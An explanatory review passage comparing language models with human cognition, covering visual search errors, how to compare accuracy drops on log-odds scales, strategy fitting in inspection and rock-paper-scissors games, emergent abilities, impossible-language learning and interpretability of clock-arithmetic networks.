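Errors tell us more when we separate pictures with a target from pictures without one. People more often missed a target than reported one that wasn't there. In the basic conjunction search, the models did the opposite. They missed the target in at most 9 per cent of the pictures that had one, but with 256 shapes they reported a target in more than half of the pictures without one. When only surface texture distinguished the target, the models showed an extreme form of the human bias, missing about half of the targets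 and almost never reporting one that wasn't there.

People also take longer when a search gets harder, but a model that answers immediately has no direct counterpart to this delay. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) therefore counted the reasoning tokens that models wrote before answering. GPT-5.5's token count rose with the number of letters in conjunction search but stayed flat when a red T was the only red letter, as human response times do.

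But GPT-5.5 wrote more extra tokens per letter when the target was present (about 5) than when it was absent (about 3). People instead need about 26 milliseconds per extra letter to decide that a target is absent and 9 to find one that is present, presumably because they can stop when they find it. Wick concludes that the model does not scan the items as people do.

Another of Wick's experiments weakens this conclusion. When all the letters were black and the model had to find a T among Ls, GPT-5.5 wrote 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, the same order as in humans. The reversal therefore depends on the kind of search. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote only three or four tokens on the same pictures, whatever their size, and was always right. It may have searched without writing out the steps, so a flat token count doesn't show that a search was effortless.

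The human curve also fits more than one mechanism. The classic explanation is that people inspect items one after another, but Zhang and colleagues note that a limited-capacity process that handles many items at once could explain it too.

### When is one drop larger than another?

Difficulty curves raise a statistical problem that also came up with the altered false-belief stories. Suppose making a task harder lowers people's scores from 98 to 95 per cent and a model's from 80 to 61. The model's score seems to fall far more, but this depends on how we measure the drops.

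| | People, 98% to 95% | Model, 80% to 61% | Who suffers more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 3 | 19 | The model |
| Log-odds lost | 0.95 | 0.94 | Neither |
| Growth in errors | 2.5 times | 1.95 times | People |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02), or 3.89, at 98 per cent and 2.94 at 95 per cent, a fall of 0.95. The model's log-odds fall by almost the same amount, from 1.39 to 0.45. In the scheme used earlier for long multiplication, log-odds equal *c* − *d*, capacity minus difficulty, as long as no auxiliary factor interferes, so the change made the task harder by almost the same amount for both.

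Choosing log-odds therefore means accepting a theory about how capacity and difficulty combine. If that theory is wrong, equal losses in log-odds don't mean the change affected people and the model equally.

Statisticians call it an interaction when a change affects one group more than another. Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. If a model's scores fall while people's hold steady or rise, no such rescaling can make the two changes equal. For example, moving the empty cell in Lewis and Mitchell's digit puzzles lowered GPT-4's score but not people's. An interaction also remains if the range covered by one drop contains the range covered by the other. A fall from 95 to 60 per cent is larger than a fall from 90 to 80 on every such scale, because it covers the same range and more. When both groups' scores fall and neither range contains the other,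 as in the table, some rescaling will make the two drops equal.

The *CogBattery* results show how much the choice of scale can matter. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. *CogBattery* replaced the ink with a written colour label. Conflict between word and colour lowered people's accuracy from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent and the models' average from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent. The models' drop is about seven times as large as people's in percentage points, but about twice as large in log-odds (2.31 compared with 1.19). The models still seem more susceptible to conflict, but much of the apparent gap came from the scale. The gap was also small for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

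In digit span tests, people and models found opposite tasks harder, an interaction that no rescaling of the scores can remove. People correctly repeated three digits backwards 96 per cent of the time, but nine digits forwards only 33 per cent of the time. The models scored 61 per cent on the backward task and 75 per cent on the forward one. This reversal need not reflect a different kind of memory, because the models could still see the digits and only had to copy them in the forward task, while people had to remember them.

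Sripada's own experiments need the same check. In a study not yet published at the time of the interview, Sripada's laboratory gave a small model, Gemma 2B, prompts such as "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", sometimes after a rule that swapped the colours. A very long rule impaired the model only when the rule conflicted with the automatic answer, a pattern Sripada regards as human-like. But a uniform effect could look selective in the same way. If a long rule lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every item, accuracy would fall from 99 to 97 per cent on easy items and from 70 to 46 per cent on conflicting ones. Researchers can easily test for this by comparing the change in log-odds on the two kinds of item, because a language model provides its probabilities directly.

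### Missing the same items

Two systems with the same average score may fail on different questions, so researchers can also compare their errors question by question. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, we should expect both to be right on 64 questions and both to be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. Agreement on many more than 68 may suggest a common process.

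But unequal difficulty can produce the same result. Suppose 50 of the items are so easy that nobody misses them, and the person and the model each get a random 60 per cent of the others right. Both still score 80, but they agree on about 76 items without sharing any process. A better comparison uses equally hard items, or tests whether a model agrees with people more than its accuracy and each item's difficulty would predict.

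The content of a wrong answer can be more informative than where it occurs. In the Stroop task with conflicting colours, models gave the written word in 84 per cent of their errors, compared with 56 per cent for people. The written word therefore caused most of the models' errors, while other slips made up a larger share of people's errors, perhaps because people were answering quickly.

In another task, 2-back, the subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. People and models both wrongly accept a letter more often if it matches one at a nearby position, such as three places back. But Hou and colleagues found that the models also accepted 33 per cent of ordinary wrong letters, against 7 per cent for people, and hardly distinguished correct matches from near misses. A study that reported only the shared effect might wrongly conclude that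 people and models make the same mistakes. Many of the models may not have been doing the task. Some of the difference could also come from the change of format, because nobody gave people the text versions.

### Which strategy fits each choice?

A more demanding method is to write several possible strategies as equations and test which one best predicts each subject's next action. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, with 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models from 2025. Mentalization is another name for theory of mind. The subjects played games, so they had to act on their expectations about an opponent instead of answering questions about a story.

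In the inspection game, the subject plays an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking if not. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices shaped the employee's expectations. Sixty-seven people played, believing they faced another person.

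Sohail and colleagues compared four strategies:

- A reinforcement learner repeats whatever has paid well, without considering the employer.
- A fictitious player estimates how likely the employer is to inspect and chooses the best response.
- An influence player also considers how its own choices affect what the employer will do.
- A fixed-mix player chooses at random with constant probabilities and never learns.

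The fictitious player updates its estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + *η* × (what happened − old estimate)

where "what happened" is 1 for an inspection and 0 otherwise. If *η* is 0.3 and the old estimate is 0.50, an inspection raises it to 0.65. An influence player that has just shirked also expects the employer to become more suspicious, and raises its estimate further. A second number, *κ*, sets the weight of this adjustment. Two players with *κ* at 0.1 and 0.2 differ in degree. A player whose *κ* is always zero lacks the component altogether.

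Fitting a strategy means finding the values of *η* and *κ* that give the subject's actual choices the highest probability. A small advantage on each choice becomes a large one over many choices. If one strategy gives every actual choice a probability of 0.62 and another gives it 0.60, the full set of 150 choices is 137 times as probable under the first. Sohail and colleagues also penalised strategies with more adjustable numbers, because they can fit chance patterns in the data.

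Three of the language models played with an ordinary prompt and also with one that made them predict the employer's choice first. GPT-5, which already reasons before answering, played with only the ordinary prompt. The payoffs below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Average payoff | Compared with people | Best-fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.56 | No clear difference | Influence play |
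| GPT-5 | 0.53 | No clear difference | Influence play |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.50 | Lower | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 0.45 | Lower | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | Lower | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | Lower | Reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 0.28 | Lower | None beat the fixed mix |

Both groups that matched people's payoffs also matched their best-fitting strategy, influence play. The evidence for a common process is weak on the human side. The published fit statistics imply that influence play gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 0.544, compared with 0.541 for the fixed mix, which learns nothing. For GPT-5 the figures were 0.57 and 0.53. Differences between individuals are better evidence for influence play in people. Those with a higher fitted *κ* switched between working and shirking more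 often and earned more, as the strategy predicts. Runs of the same language model varied too little for this test.

The strategy that fits best on a list can still describe behaviour badly. DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt chose to work in 1.4 per cent of rounds, but when Sohail and colleagues simulated a reinforcement learner with DeepSeek's fitted values, it worked in 66 per cent. Influence play passed this check for people. For GPT-5, it reproduced the payoff and how often GPT-5 worked, but it predicted switches in 43 per cent of rounds, whereas GPT-5 switched in 53 per cent.

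Higher payoffs didn't always come from better predictions of the opponent. When DeepSeek and Gemini had to predict first, both earned much more than before, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. DeepSeek had been shirking almost every time, and the new prompt made it shirk less often.

Payoffs in the inspection game are very weak evidence of strategy, because simulated players with different strategies earned nearly the same amount. The influence player based on people earned 0.52, the fictitious player based on DeepSeek earned 0.53, and the reinforcement learner based on DeepSeek earned 0.54. No group in the game matched human payoffs while a different strategy fit it best, but the simulations show that this could easily happen.

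If a language model matched people's payoffs while its choices fitted fictitious play, it would be playing without considering its own influence on its opponent, which people do consider. That would be a difference of kind between the strategies they used in this game. It wouldn't show that the model can't consider its influence, since it may do so only when that brings an advantage. It also wouldn't make the model a worse player. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a strategy as incompetent just because people don't use it.

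### Opponents of different depth

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played against programs with three depths of reasoning. The simplest did not reason about the player's thinking, and the most sophisticated accounted for the player's attempts to predict its moves. As opponents became more sophisticated, people's average score fell by 0.03 points per level and DeepSeek's by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06. GPT-5 scored higher than every other group at each level.

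GPT-5's scores rose while people's fell, so no rescaling of the scores can remove this interaction. But the language models saw a record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would make the comparison stronger. Until someone does, better memory could explain GPT-5's advantage just as well as deeper reasoning about the opponent could.

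A strategy called CHASE, in which a player keeps revising its estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons and tries to stay one step ahead, fitted people best. It also fitted DeepSeek best, although DeepSeek scored much worse. If people and DeepSeek share a strategy but use different settings, the difference is one of degree. For GPT-5, the selected strategy was ToMk, in which a player reasons through one or more layers of what the opponent will do. But CHASE predicted GPT-5's choices equally well, and ranked lower only because the comparison penalised it for being more complex. The different strategies selected for people and GPT-5 are therefore poor evidence that their processes differ.

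### Could a model have copied human errors?

Even when a model's errors match human errors precisely, the model may have picked them up from its training text. In the Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), the researcher Jake Russin points out that training on human language rewards models for imitating human thought. GPT-4's apparent anxiety raises the same doubt.

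This objection weakens the evidence from errors that match human ones, but not from errors that don't. The models that kept reporting non-existent yellow squares probably didn't learn to do so from people. The objection also applies more to some matches than others. A model can easily copy a bias that appears in written arguments, but ordinary text contains hardly any trace of the extra milliseconds people need to search a crowded picture.

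One control for copying is to look for effects that the training data does not record. Sutton, in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, describes work by the psychologist Richard Lewis in which patterns of memory retrieval inside transformers predicted how long readers' eyes rested on each word. Nobody had trained the models to predict eye movements, so direct copying is unlikely, although both measures might simply reflect how complicated a sentence is.

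Researchers can also test models on material with no human precedent, such as random sequences of tokens. A model that shows a forward tendency on these sequences can't be repeating what people wrote about them. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) traces how such effects develop during training and removes induction heads to find out what they contribute. A stronger control would be to train a network on artificial data that no person produced. If the human pattern still appeared, imitation could not explain it, though the network's design or the structure of the data might.

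Forecasts by other models, like those Schulz and Scheuber collected for the anxiety questionnaire, are a weaker control. Even if the forecasts don't predict the human result, a model may still have copied it, because models can reproduce patterns they can't describe.

Researchers can vary conditions in a way no published experiment has tried, and write down in advance which errors each mechanism would produce. If a model has learned only that people forget the middle of a list, there is no reason to expect its errors to match theirs when, for example, an unexpected sound or symbol interrupts the list at different points.

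Sripada explains the likenesses by convergence instead of copying. On this view, which Sripada credits to Dan Yamins and Rosa Cao, hard problems, unlike easy ones, have few solutions, so systems that solve them end up alike. Yamins and Nayebi develop the idea for artificial networks and brains in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). The idea suggests that more capable models should generally resemble people more closely. Hou and colleagues found no consistent trend like this among their 54 models, but many of the tasks were simple, and the idea concerns hard problems.

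### Prediction without explanation

Centaur is a language model deliberately trained to copy human choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues took a model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted human choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. Binz and colleagues first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, but toned down that claim in the published version.

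In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. They argue that it could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that no human shows, such as memories getting stronger with time or long lists being easier to remember than short ones. Established theories of cognition, such as ACT-R, rule these patterns out, so when ACT-R fits data on human forgetting, the fit is evidence for the theory.

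Orr and colleagues add that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the parameters had already been fitted to ordinary text. Their main objection doesn't depend on that comparison. Centaur was trained to reproduce human choices, so we should expect its choices to match people's whether or not it works as they do.

The strategies that Sohail and colleagues fitted are much more restrictive than Centaur. A reinforcement learner could not reproduce DeepSeek's constant shirking, which showed that it was the wrong description of DeepSeek's behavior. With enough training, Centaur might have predicted the shirking almost perfectly without explaining it.

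Centaur can still help researchers find gaps in their explanations. If it predicts people's choices in a game much better than influence play does, there is some regularity that influence play misses. Researchers can then look for the rounds where the two predictions differ most, propose a process that would explain people's choices in those rounds, and test it on new players.

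## What does it show when a gap closes with scale or training?

Language models have closed many of their gaps with people as developers made them larger and trained them for longer. The continuity argument is that if scores rise smoothly from one model to the next until they reach the human level, the earlier models must have had less of what people have, so the gap was one of degree. Darwin reasoned similarly from the beginnings of memory and reason in animals.

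### Two benchmarks that moved quickly

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 specialists in fields from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. In January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that OpenAI's o1 got 8 per cent of the full set right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent when allowed to use tools.

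The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The starting score on Humanity's Last Exam was low partly by design. Phan and colleagues tried every proposed question on several leading models and rejected the ones the models could answer. An equally capable model that wasn't used in this filtering would score higher, because it would fail on different questions. Some of the early rise may therefore come from the filtering rather than from better models. The filtering can't explain a score of 74 per cent, but it makes 8 per cent a poor measure of what o1 could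 do.

Refusals also lowered one of the scores in between. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53 per cent while refusing 9 per cent of the questions. If the refusals counted as errors, the model was right on about 58 per cent of the questions it answered.

Only the Remote Labor Index has a built-in human level. No single person could answer most of Humanity's Last Exam, so a model's score on it can rise from 8 to 74 per cent without approaching or passing any particular human score.

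### What a rising score establishes

These results refute the claim that the earlier scores marked a fixed limit for language models. Linguists had made several such claims. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recall a 2015 review which held that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from an ungrammatical variant without built-in formal structures. The scepticism was understandable at the time, since a leading network of 2011 had produced text such as "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests". Today's models write fluent, grammatical English without having been given a grammar.

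When a gap closes, it doesn't follow that the earlier models had a weaker version of what people have, because much else changed along with size. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and o1 did not. The model probably couldn't just look up the answers, since Phan and colleagues chose questions that a quick internet search would not solve, but tools may have done some of the calculation for it. Newer models also write out far more reasoning. On its own set of tests, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 275 million tokens of output from the model, against a median of 73 million for comparable models.

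A change in training can lead models to learn a different procedure. To turn "The girl who can swim has left" into a question, a speaker must move "has", the main verb's auxiliary, to the front. A system that moves whichever auxiliary comes first will produce "Can the girl who swim has left?" Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe recurrent networks, an older type of model, that learned this faulty rule. Ahuja and colleagues later trained language models on the same data with a different objective, and these learned the rule that depends on sentence structure. A graph of scores would show only an improvement, even though the later models had learned a different rule.

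High scores can also come from a narrower ability than the one people use. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews tests in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models do well on items like those they trained on, but their scores drop quickly on items from other sources. Lappin concludes that they are using powerful pattern recognition instead of deeper reasoning. The drop is evidence of a difference between models and people, though comparing it with people's scores on the same two sets of items would make that evidence stronger.

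Even if only size had changed, a smooth rise in scores could hide missing components, as gradual scores can in tests of colour discrimination. The total score rises steadily if each new model acquires a few more of the separate processes an exam requires.

### Sudden jumps

Some scores have risen suddenly rather than gradually as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including two- and three-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. An ability like this looks like a threshold difference.

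Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. When they instead counted the tokens in an answer that would need correcting, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

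As with the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates add up when every step has to be right. The table shows how often a ten-step answer is fully correct as accuracy per step improves, if errors at different steps are independent.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

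When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the score for whole answers rises more than fivefold, even though nothing new has appeared in the model. The rise looks even more like a jump when answers have more steps.

The reply shows that a jump in scores is weak evidence of a threshold, but it doesn't show that thresholds never occur, because partial credit can hide them. The product of 4,387 and 9,126 is 40,035,762. A system that has memorized 44 × 91 = 4,004 can estimate the product as 40,040,000, which gets the first three digits right. It can also get the last digit from 7 × 6 = 42, for a total of four digits out of eight, without carrying anything from one column to the next. Its partial-credit score would rise smoothly as its estimates improved, even if it still had no process for carrying. To find out whether the ability to carry appears suddenly,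 researchers would have to score the middle digits separately.

In at least one case, theory predicts that a model's mechanism changes suddenly as its training data becomes more varied. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a result by Kawata and colleagues about how a transformer learns to retrieve something from earlier in a sequence. When its training data has little variety, it learns a shortcut based on position that fails on unfamiliar sequences, but with enough variety it develops an induction head, which works on those too.

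Whether this is a threshold difference or a difference of kind depends on what we compare. Two finished networks on opposite sides of the switch differ in kind, since only one has an induction head. But the same design and training method produced both, and for that method the difference is a threshold in the variety of the data. Penn and colleagues similarly distinguished what an adult animal's mind contains from the potential its species starts with. When a gap closes with scale, it shows that the design could reach the human score, but the smaller model may still have lacked a component altogether.

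### Did more capacity make humans unique?

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi give a similar explanation of the human mind. Many theories hold that humans evolved a special component, such as one for grammar or for reasoning about relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the evidence for such components is confounded, because humans can also process more information than other animals and share more of it among memory, attention and learning. They think a general increase in this capacity was enough to produce abilities that no other animal has.

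If they are right, the difference between humans and other animals is a threshold difference. Their view fits Halford's emphasis on working memory and conflicts with Penn and colleagues' hypothesis that humans have an extra system for representing roles.

Language models make it more plausible that the human mind arose through more capacity. GPT-2 and its successors share a basic design, and developers did not add a part for grammar or one for logic to get from fluent but chaotic English to competent programming. But they did add new kinds of training, so capacity was not the only thing that changed. The models also learned from text by people who already had the abilities in question. Our ancestors had no such text, and inventing an ability may take more capacity than learning it from text. Even if more capacity could have produced the human mind, evolution may have taken another path.

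### How many words does a learner need?

Children learn to talk from far less language than most models receive. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble the language an English-speaking child encounters. Its full version has about 100 million words, or about 27,000 a day over ten years. The Qwen2.5 models in the same study were trained on 18 trillion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a child hearing 27,000 words a day would need more than a million years to hear that much.

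That ratio exaggerates the amount of text needed for grammar. In 2023 the BabyLM Challenge invited researchers to train the best model possible on no more than 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues reported that, on the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words. Its training repeated the same text many times, which children can't do, although they may replay some experiences in sleep. Much of the text in larger collections presumably teaches models other things, such as facts and programming.

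Children also learn what to expect of words they haven't heard yet. A child who knows that balls are round and that spoons are spoon-shaped may expect the next new noun to name things of a single shape. Psychologists call a general expectation like this an overhypothesis. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* tested whether ordinary pretraining gives models such expectations, and concluded that they retrieve stored examples instead. But it also describes a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained on many small artificial languages, which came to expect a new word to refer to something that had no name yet, as children do. Ordinary training had apparently failed to give models a kind of expectation that transformers can learn.

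### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Noam Chomsky explains how quickly children learn language by a universal grammar, a set of inborn constraints on which languages a person can learn. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) quotes a 2023 newspaper essay in which Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks the supposed constraints, for example by placing a word according to a count of the words before it. If the claim is true, people have a constraint that models lack, which would be a difference of kind even though it would make the models more flexible learners.

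In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by training GPT-2 from scratch on the BabyLM dataset and on altered copies of it. They altered tokens, but for simplicity this example uses whole words, starting with the original sentence "He cleans his very messy room today".

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the sentence | today room messy very his cleans He |
| Put every other word first, then the rest | He his messy today cleans very room |
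| Mark a singular verb four words late, with S | He clean his very messy room S today |
| Shuffle by a fixed pattern for each sentence length | messy He today very cleans room his |
| Shuffle at random | a different order every time |

Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and randomly shuffled English was the hardest to learn. Models that had learned ordinary verb endings also assigned lower probability to misplaced endings than did models that had learned the counting rule. They trained each model five times from different starting points, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the main results.

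Bowers and Mitchell object that any learner would find the shuffled languages hard, because a randomly shuffled language has no word order to learn and the fixed shuffles amount to a separate arbitrary language for every sentence length. They also point out that GPT-2 learned several of the other altered languages almost as easily as English. They argue that these successes are the important evidence, because a model that learns a language humans cannot learn lacks a constraint that humans have. In their view, failures prove little, since every learning method does badly on some kinds of data.

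Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the disputed study, reply that every altered language was harder than English. Both descriptions can be true. A small but reliable difference refutes the original claim that models learn the two kinds of language equally well. But a small difference is weak evidence that models share a constraint strong enough to explain which languages exist.

### Nine languages and larger models

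The difference may not be reliable outside English. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is close to chance.

That total combines very different results. Swapping neighbouring words made the language harder for GPT-2 in eight cases out of nine. Reversing whole sentences and exchanging the first and third words each did so in only two. GPT-2 therefore seems sensitive to some changes and not others, which the total doesn't show. A count also treats a tiny difference like a large one. Exchanging two words leaves most of a long sentence intact, so a learner with a strong preference for natural order might still show almost no effect.

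Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used different training settings. They acknowledge that this might explain the disagreement, but argue that a good measure of how easily something is learned shouldn't depend on such details. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to use GPT-2's learning curves to explain the world's languages.

In the first experiment of *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 again did better on natural language. Its final loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about twice as high for an impossible negation rule as for English, and slightly higher still for reversed text. But each figure comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much it would vary from run to run.

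Jia and colleagues examined larger models. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity compared with the matching version of ordinary English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb marked four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Sentence partly reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Every other word first | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
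| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely on meaning more than on grammar, and so can master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable. A simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already learned English from trillions of tokens, so it could treat partly reversed English as a code for ordinary English. A child who grew up hearing only partly reversed English would have no ordinary English to decode it into.

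Whether a gap shrinks also depends on the scale used to measure it, as the drops in human and model accuracy did. Training minimises the loss, so we can express each gap as a share of it. Putting every other word first raises GPT-2's loss by 8 per cent and that of the largest Qwen model by 11, so by this measure the gap has grown. The gap for late verb marking shrinks on both measures, falling from 9 per cent of the loss to 1. The two Qwen models make a cleaner comparison, because they were trained on the same amount of text and differ mainly in size. Between them, all the gaps except the one for random shuffling get smaller on both measures. Greater size therefore seems to reduce the gaps, but it accounts for much less of the change than a comparison with GPT-2 suggests.

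### The missing human scores

Nobody knows how much harder an impossible language would be for a child. Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that exposing children only to such a language would be deeply unethical, and that adults in experiments already know another language.

Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. By the standard that Bowers and Mitchell apply to models, these adults lacked the human constraint too. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, describe the human evidence more narrowly, as showing that activity in the brain's language networks is progressively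 inhibited when people process impossible structures. People may therefore learn such rules outside those networks, as they would learn a puzzle. If so, learning speed is the wrong measure for both people and models, and researchers should instead test whether a model handles possible and impossible rules with the same internal parts. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 developed similar, modular solutions for natural and counting-based verb marking, which is some evidence against a specialised human-like process.

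### Is needing more data a difference of degree?

The amount of data a learner needs is a quantity, but it may need more because it lacks a component. To see how starting assumptions matter, suppose a learner is deciding between an ordinary grammatical rule and a counting rule, and each sentence it hears is twice as likely under the counting rule as under the ordinary one. If it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against counting, it will reach even odds after about ten sentences. If it starts at a million to one, it will need about twenty. These two learners differ in degree. A learner that gives the counting rule no chance will never accept it, however many sentences it hears, so it differs from both in kind.

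Futrell and Mahowald think that neural networks' biases resemble the adjustable odds, and that human biases may too. Chomsky's universal grammar, at least in its stricter versions, resembles the odds of zero. The adults who learned impossible Italian are evidence that the mind as a whole does not set those odds at zero, but they don't show whether its language system does.

A very large gap in how much data a model and a child need could also come from a modest difference in one constant. Suppose a learner's error rate is *k* × *n*^−0.25, where *n* is the number of words it has received and *k* is constant for that learner. If *k* is ten times as large for the model as for the child, the model will need 10,000 times as many words to reach the same error rate, because 10,000^0.25 is 10. The two would still be improving in the same way. If the model lacked something essential, we should expect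 its errors on certain constructions to level off above the child's, however much text it received. Researchers could look for this levelling off by training the same design on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 million words and comparing its errors with those of children at different ages. Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, so a model that learned more slowly from text alone might just be missing information.

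Attempts to give models a more human starting point have had mixed results. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model first on structured artificial material made it favour natural languages over impossible ones, while training on interleaved brackets did not. Bowers and Mitchell say that Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths tried to build useful assumptions about language into a network, but that this did little to reduce the data required. A preference for natural languages and an ability to learn quickly may therefore have separate causes, although Chomsky's theory explains both by the same constraints.

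Kallini and Potts suggest that models might become more human-like if they had less memory. Many current models can look back at every earlier word in a long passage, while people forget most of the exact words within seconds. A learner with a short memory would have trouble with any rule that links distant words, and might come to prefer the kinds of rules that human languages have. Researchers can test this by training the same network with different limits on how far back it can look. If the human preferences appear as the limit tightens and nothing else changes, that part of the difference was one of degree, and the models had too much memory.

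## How alike must two mechanisms be, and can looking inside a model show it?

Researchers can record every number a language model calculates, change some of them partway through, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this to a person or a baboon. Interpretability research uses this access to work out what procedure a model has learned. It can show whether a process exists in the model, whether that process produces the answer, and whether another process blocks the first one.

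Showing that a model contains some information is the easiest step and proves the least. The classifiers that picked out grammatical sentences from models' internal numbers showed that the information was there, but not that the models used it. To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to intervene. They can switch off part of the network (ablation) or copy the numbers one part produces from one run of the model into another (patching). If a part carries the rule the model is following, patching in its numbers from a problem with a different rule should change the answer to fit the new rule.

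### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood cases are small networks trained only on clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 makes 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the full procedure that such networks learned. They represent each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is 300 degrees and 3 is 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which points the same way as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The networks hold the cosine and sine of each angle and combine them by rules from school trigonometry, such as:

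cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Each possible answer's score is then the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, the maximum.

On a large clock, a single circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With 59 numbers, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994. The networks therefore use several circles, each with the same numbers in a different order. On a circle where each number sits 17 places on from the one before, that neighbour scores −0.24. Adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.76 for the neighbour. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account partly by removing particular circles from the calculation.

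Memorised answers interfered with this procedure for a while, and scores on new sums jumped when training cleared those answers away. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) stresses that the components that carry out the procedure were in place before the jump. A sudden improvement in scores can therefore come well after the components behind it have formed, which no test of the model's answers would have revealed.

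### Two procedures for the same sums

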